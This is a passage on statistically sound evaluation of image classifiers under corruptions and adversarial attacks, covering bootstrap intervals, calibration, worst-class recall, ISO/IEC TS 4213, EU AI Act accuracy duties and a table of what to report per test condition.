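ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification for measuring classifier performance, includes McNemar's test. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) reproduces the specification without changes. The specification also warns about running many tests at once. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for ten classes and 99% for the 90 kinds of mistake in a ten-class matrix. A tester who searches the whole matrix for significant changes therefore needs a stricter significance threshold for each cell.

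For ECE, AUROC and other measures without a simple formula, the bootstrap gives an approximate interval:

1. Draw $n$ images at random from the $n$ test images, allowing repeats.
2. Recompute every measure on this new sample.
3. Repeat, for example 2,000 times as Budhkar and colleagues did.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The intervals account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the network or restarting the attack from another random point could change the results by more. The bootstrap also never puts an image into an empty cell, so it gives an interval of exactly zero for any confusion that didn't occur in the test. Bootstrap ECE values tend to be too high because repeated images add noise to the bins, on top of ECE's usual upward bias on small samples.

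Corrupted copies of one photograph are not independent images. ImageNet-C has 75 versions of each of the 50 validation images in a class, or 3,750 images per class. If the classifier's successes on versions of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,750 images provide only as much information as about 99 independent ones. The margin of error at 50% recall is then ±9.9 points, rather than the ±1.6 points it would be if all the images were independent. When bootstrapping, the tester should resample photographs and keep all versions of each one together.

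### A thousand classes and 75 conditions

An ImageNet confusion matrix has 999,000 cells off the diagonal. A network with 76% accuracy makes 12,000 errors on the 50,000 validation images, so at least 98.8% of those cells are empty and printing the matrix would be pointless. A list of the 20 or so most common confusions, with counts, is much more readable, and a small matrix of superclasses can go beside it.

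Worst-class accuracy is also imprecise when each class has few images. In Shah and colleagues' attack-free evaluation, two of the five ImageNet models had a class with a score of zero, although their average scores were 0.28 and 0.36. A zero is a serious warning about that class, but small differences between weak classes mean little because, with 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, the paper's formula guarantees each class score only to within 0.41, compared with 0.069 for CIFAR-10. Average recall over the worst 50 classes is steadier than the single lowest recall. To avoid choosing classes that scored low by chance, the tester can pick the 50 on half of the images and measure recall on the other half.

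Averages over corruptions and severities can also hide differences in accuracy and calibration. Suppose a classifier's accuracy at the five severities of fog is 90%, 85%, 75%, 55% and 20%. The average is 65%, but a driver in thick fog needs to know about the 20%. Calibration errors can also cancel out. If the classifier is underconfident by 0.08 in light fog and overconfident by 0.08 in thick fog, pooling the images could give an ECE near zero. Averaging the separate ECEs gives 0.08 but doesn't show that the classifier went from underconfident to overconfident.

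Averaging confusion matrices across corruptions obscures any bias towards a particular label. On CIFAR-10, strong noise often shifted predictions towards frog and blur shifted them towards cat. If each label receives 200 of 300 predictions under one corruption and 50 under the other, both average 125, only 25 above the correct number. The separate matrices would show two-thirds of the images going to one class in each condition, which is a serious fault. If there is no room for 75 matrices, the report can print the averages alongside the worst condition and publish the rest as files.

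### What standards and the law ask for

ISO/IEC TS 4213 supports much of this advice about classes and sampling. It advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced. In its three-class example, the classifier has 85.9% accuracy but only 29% recall for the smallest class, and always predicting the largest class would have given 86.7% accuracy.

The specification recommends reporting the source, size and composition of the training and test data, how the testers established the true labels, and how reliable those labels are. It also calls for counts of true and false positives at representative thresholds, and for significance tests or a statement that none were done. Testers who average a measure over classes must explain their choice of average. The specification's confusion matrices put true classes in columns, though some readers may be used to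 seeing them in rows.

None of the specification's performance measures is a calibration measure, so a test report could follow it without showing whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct about 90% of the time. A full international standard, now in draft, will replace the specification. According to ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, the draft also covers regression, clustering and recommendation, and is out for comment among member bodies.

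The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in recruitment or as safety components of products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, including measures against adversarial examples. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify which metrics to use. Instead, its second paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A provider could presumably declare only accuracy, without calibration or per-class results, if that metric was appropriate for the system.

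These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable. The rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. They were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. Providers that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the law, but only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

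The most relevant standard is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a draft dated January 2027 on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, highlights the same draft in its non-binding guide to robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists a separate part 4 on accuracy alone, so it isn't clear which document will set the rules for metrics. Until those rules are final, providers have to choose their own metrics.

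### What to report for each test condition

Most of a good report can be computed from one file with a row for each image and condition, containing the image's identifier, its true class and the classifier's probabilities. Nearly every measure then takes seconds to compute. The file is about 30 MB for CIFAR-10 under 75 corruptions. It would be 15 GB for ImageNet, but storing just the predicted class and its confidence would take about 23 MB.

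When space is limited, a paper can report each condition on one line, with accuracy, mean confidence on correct and on incorrect predictions, AUROC and worst-class recall, and put the rest in an appendix. The table applies to clean data and to each corruption, real-world shift and attack, except for entries that apply only to attacks.

| What to report | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The exact condition: data source, corruption and severity, or the attack's goal, loss, budget, steps and stopping rule | Confidence and wrong labels depend on these settings | A few lines of text |
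| Number of different images, in total and per class | Lets readers judge sampling error | None |
| Accuracy with a 95% interval, next to clean accuracy on the same images | Shows the drop, and what a defence costs when nobody attacks | One run of the classifier per condition, plus any attack |
| Mean confidence on right and on wrong predictions | Shows high confidence in errors and, with accuracy, the overall direction of miscalibration | Seconds |
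| ECE with its binning, and the Brier score | ECE shows whether confidence matches accuracy, and the Brier score penalizes uninformative confidence | The Brier score needs the probabilities of all classes |
| AUROC for right against wrong predictions | Shows whether confidence can separate out the errors | Seconds |
| Error rate and share accepted at a threshold chosen on clean data | Shows what a user would experience after an unnoticed shift | Some labelled clean images set aside for choosing the threshold |
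| Confusion matrix in counts, with rows and columns named | Shows which classes fail and which labels attract errors | Space, or a separate file when there are many classes |
| For each common confusion, mean confidence and the number above the threshold | Shows which mistakes a threshold would miss | Seconds, but small cells need checking by eye |
| Worst-class recall with its interval, or the average of the worst classes | Exposes a failed class behind a good average | More test images if classes are small |
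| Expected harm, with the cost table | Ranks models by what matters to the user | Time from people who know the application, and costs they may dispute |
| For attacks, accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to defeat any model | Shows how quickly the defence fails, and helps expose a broken attack | One attack run per budget |
| For attacks, results with a second loss and with a hard-label attack | Unusual confidence can make a single attack look weak | The largest: at 10,000 queries per image, 1,000 images take ten million predictions |
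| For classifiers that reject inputs, clean accuracy at each rejection threshold, as Carlini and colleagues recommend | A defence can look robust by refusing ordinary images | Seconds |
| The file of predictions, with the code and the model | Lets others recompute every figure and try stronger attacks | Storage, and the developer's permission to release the model |
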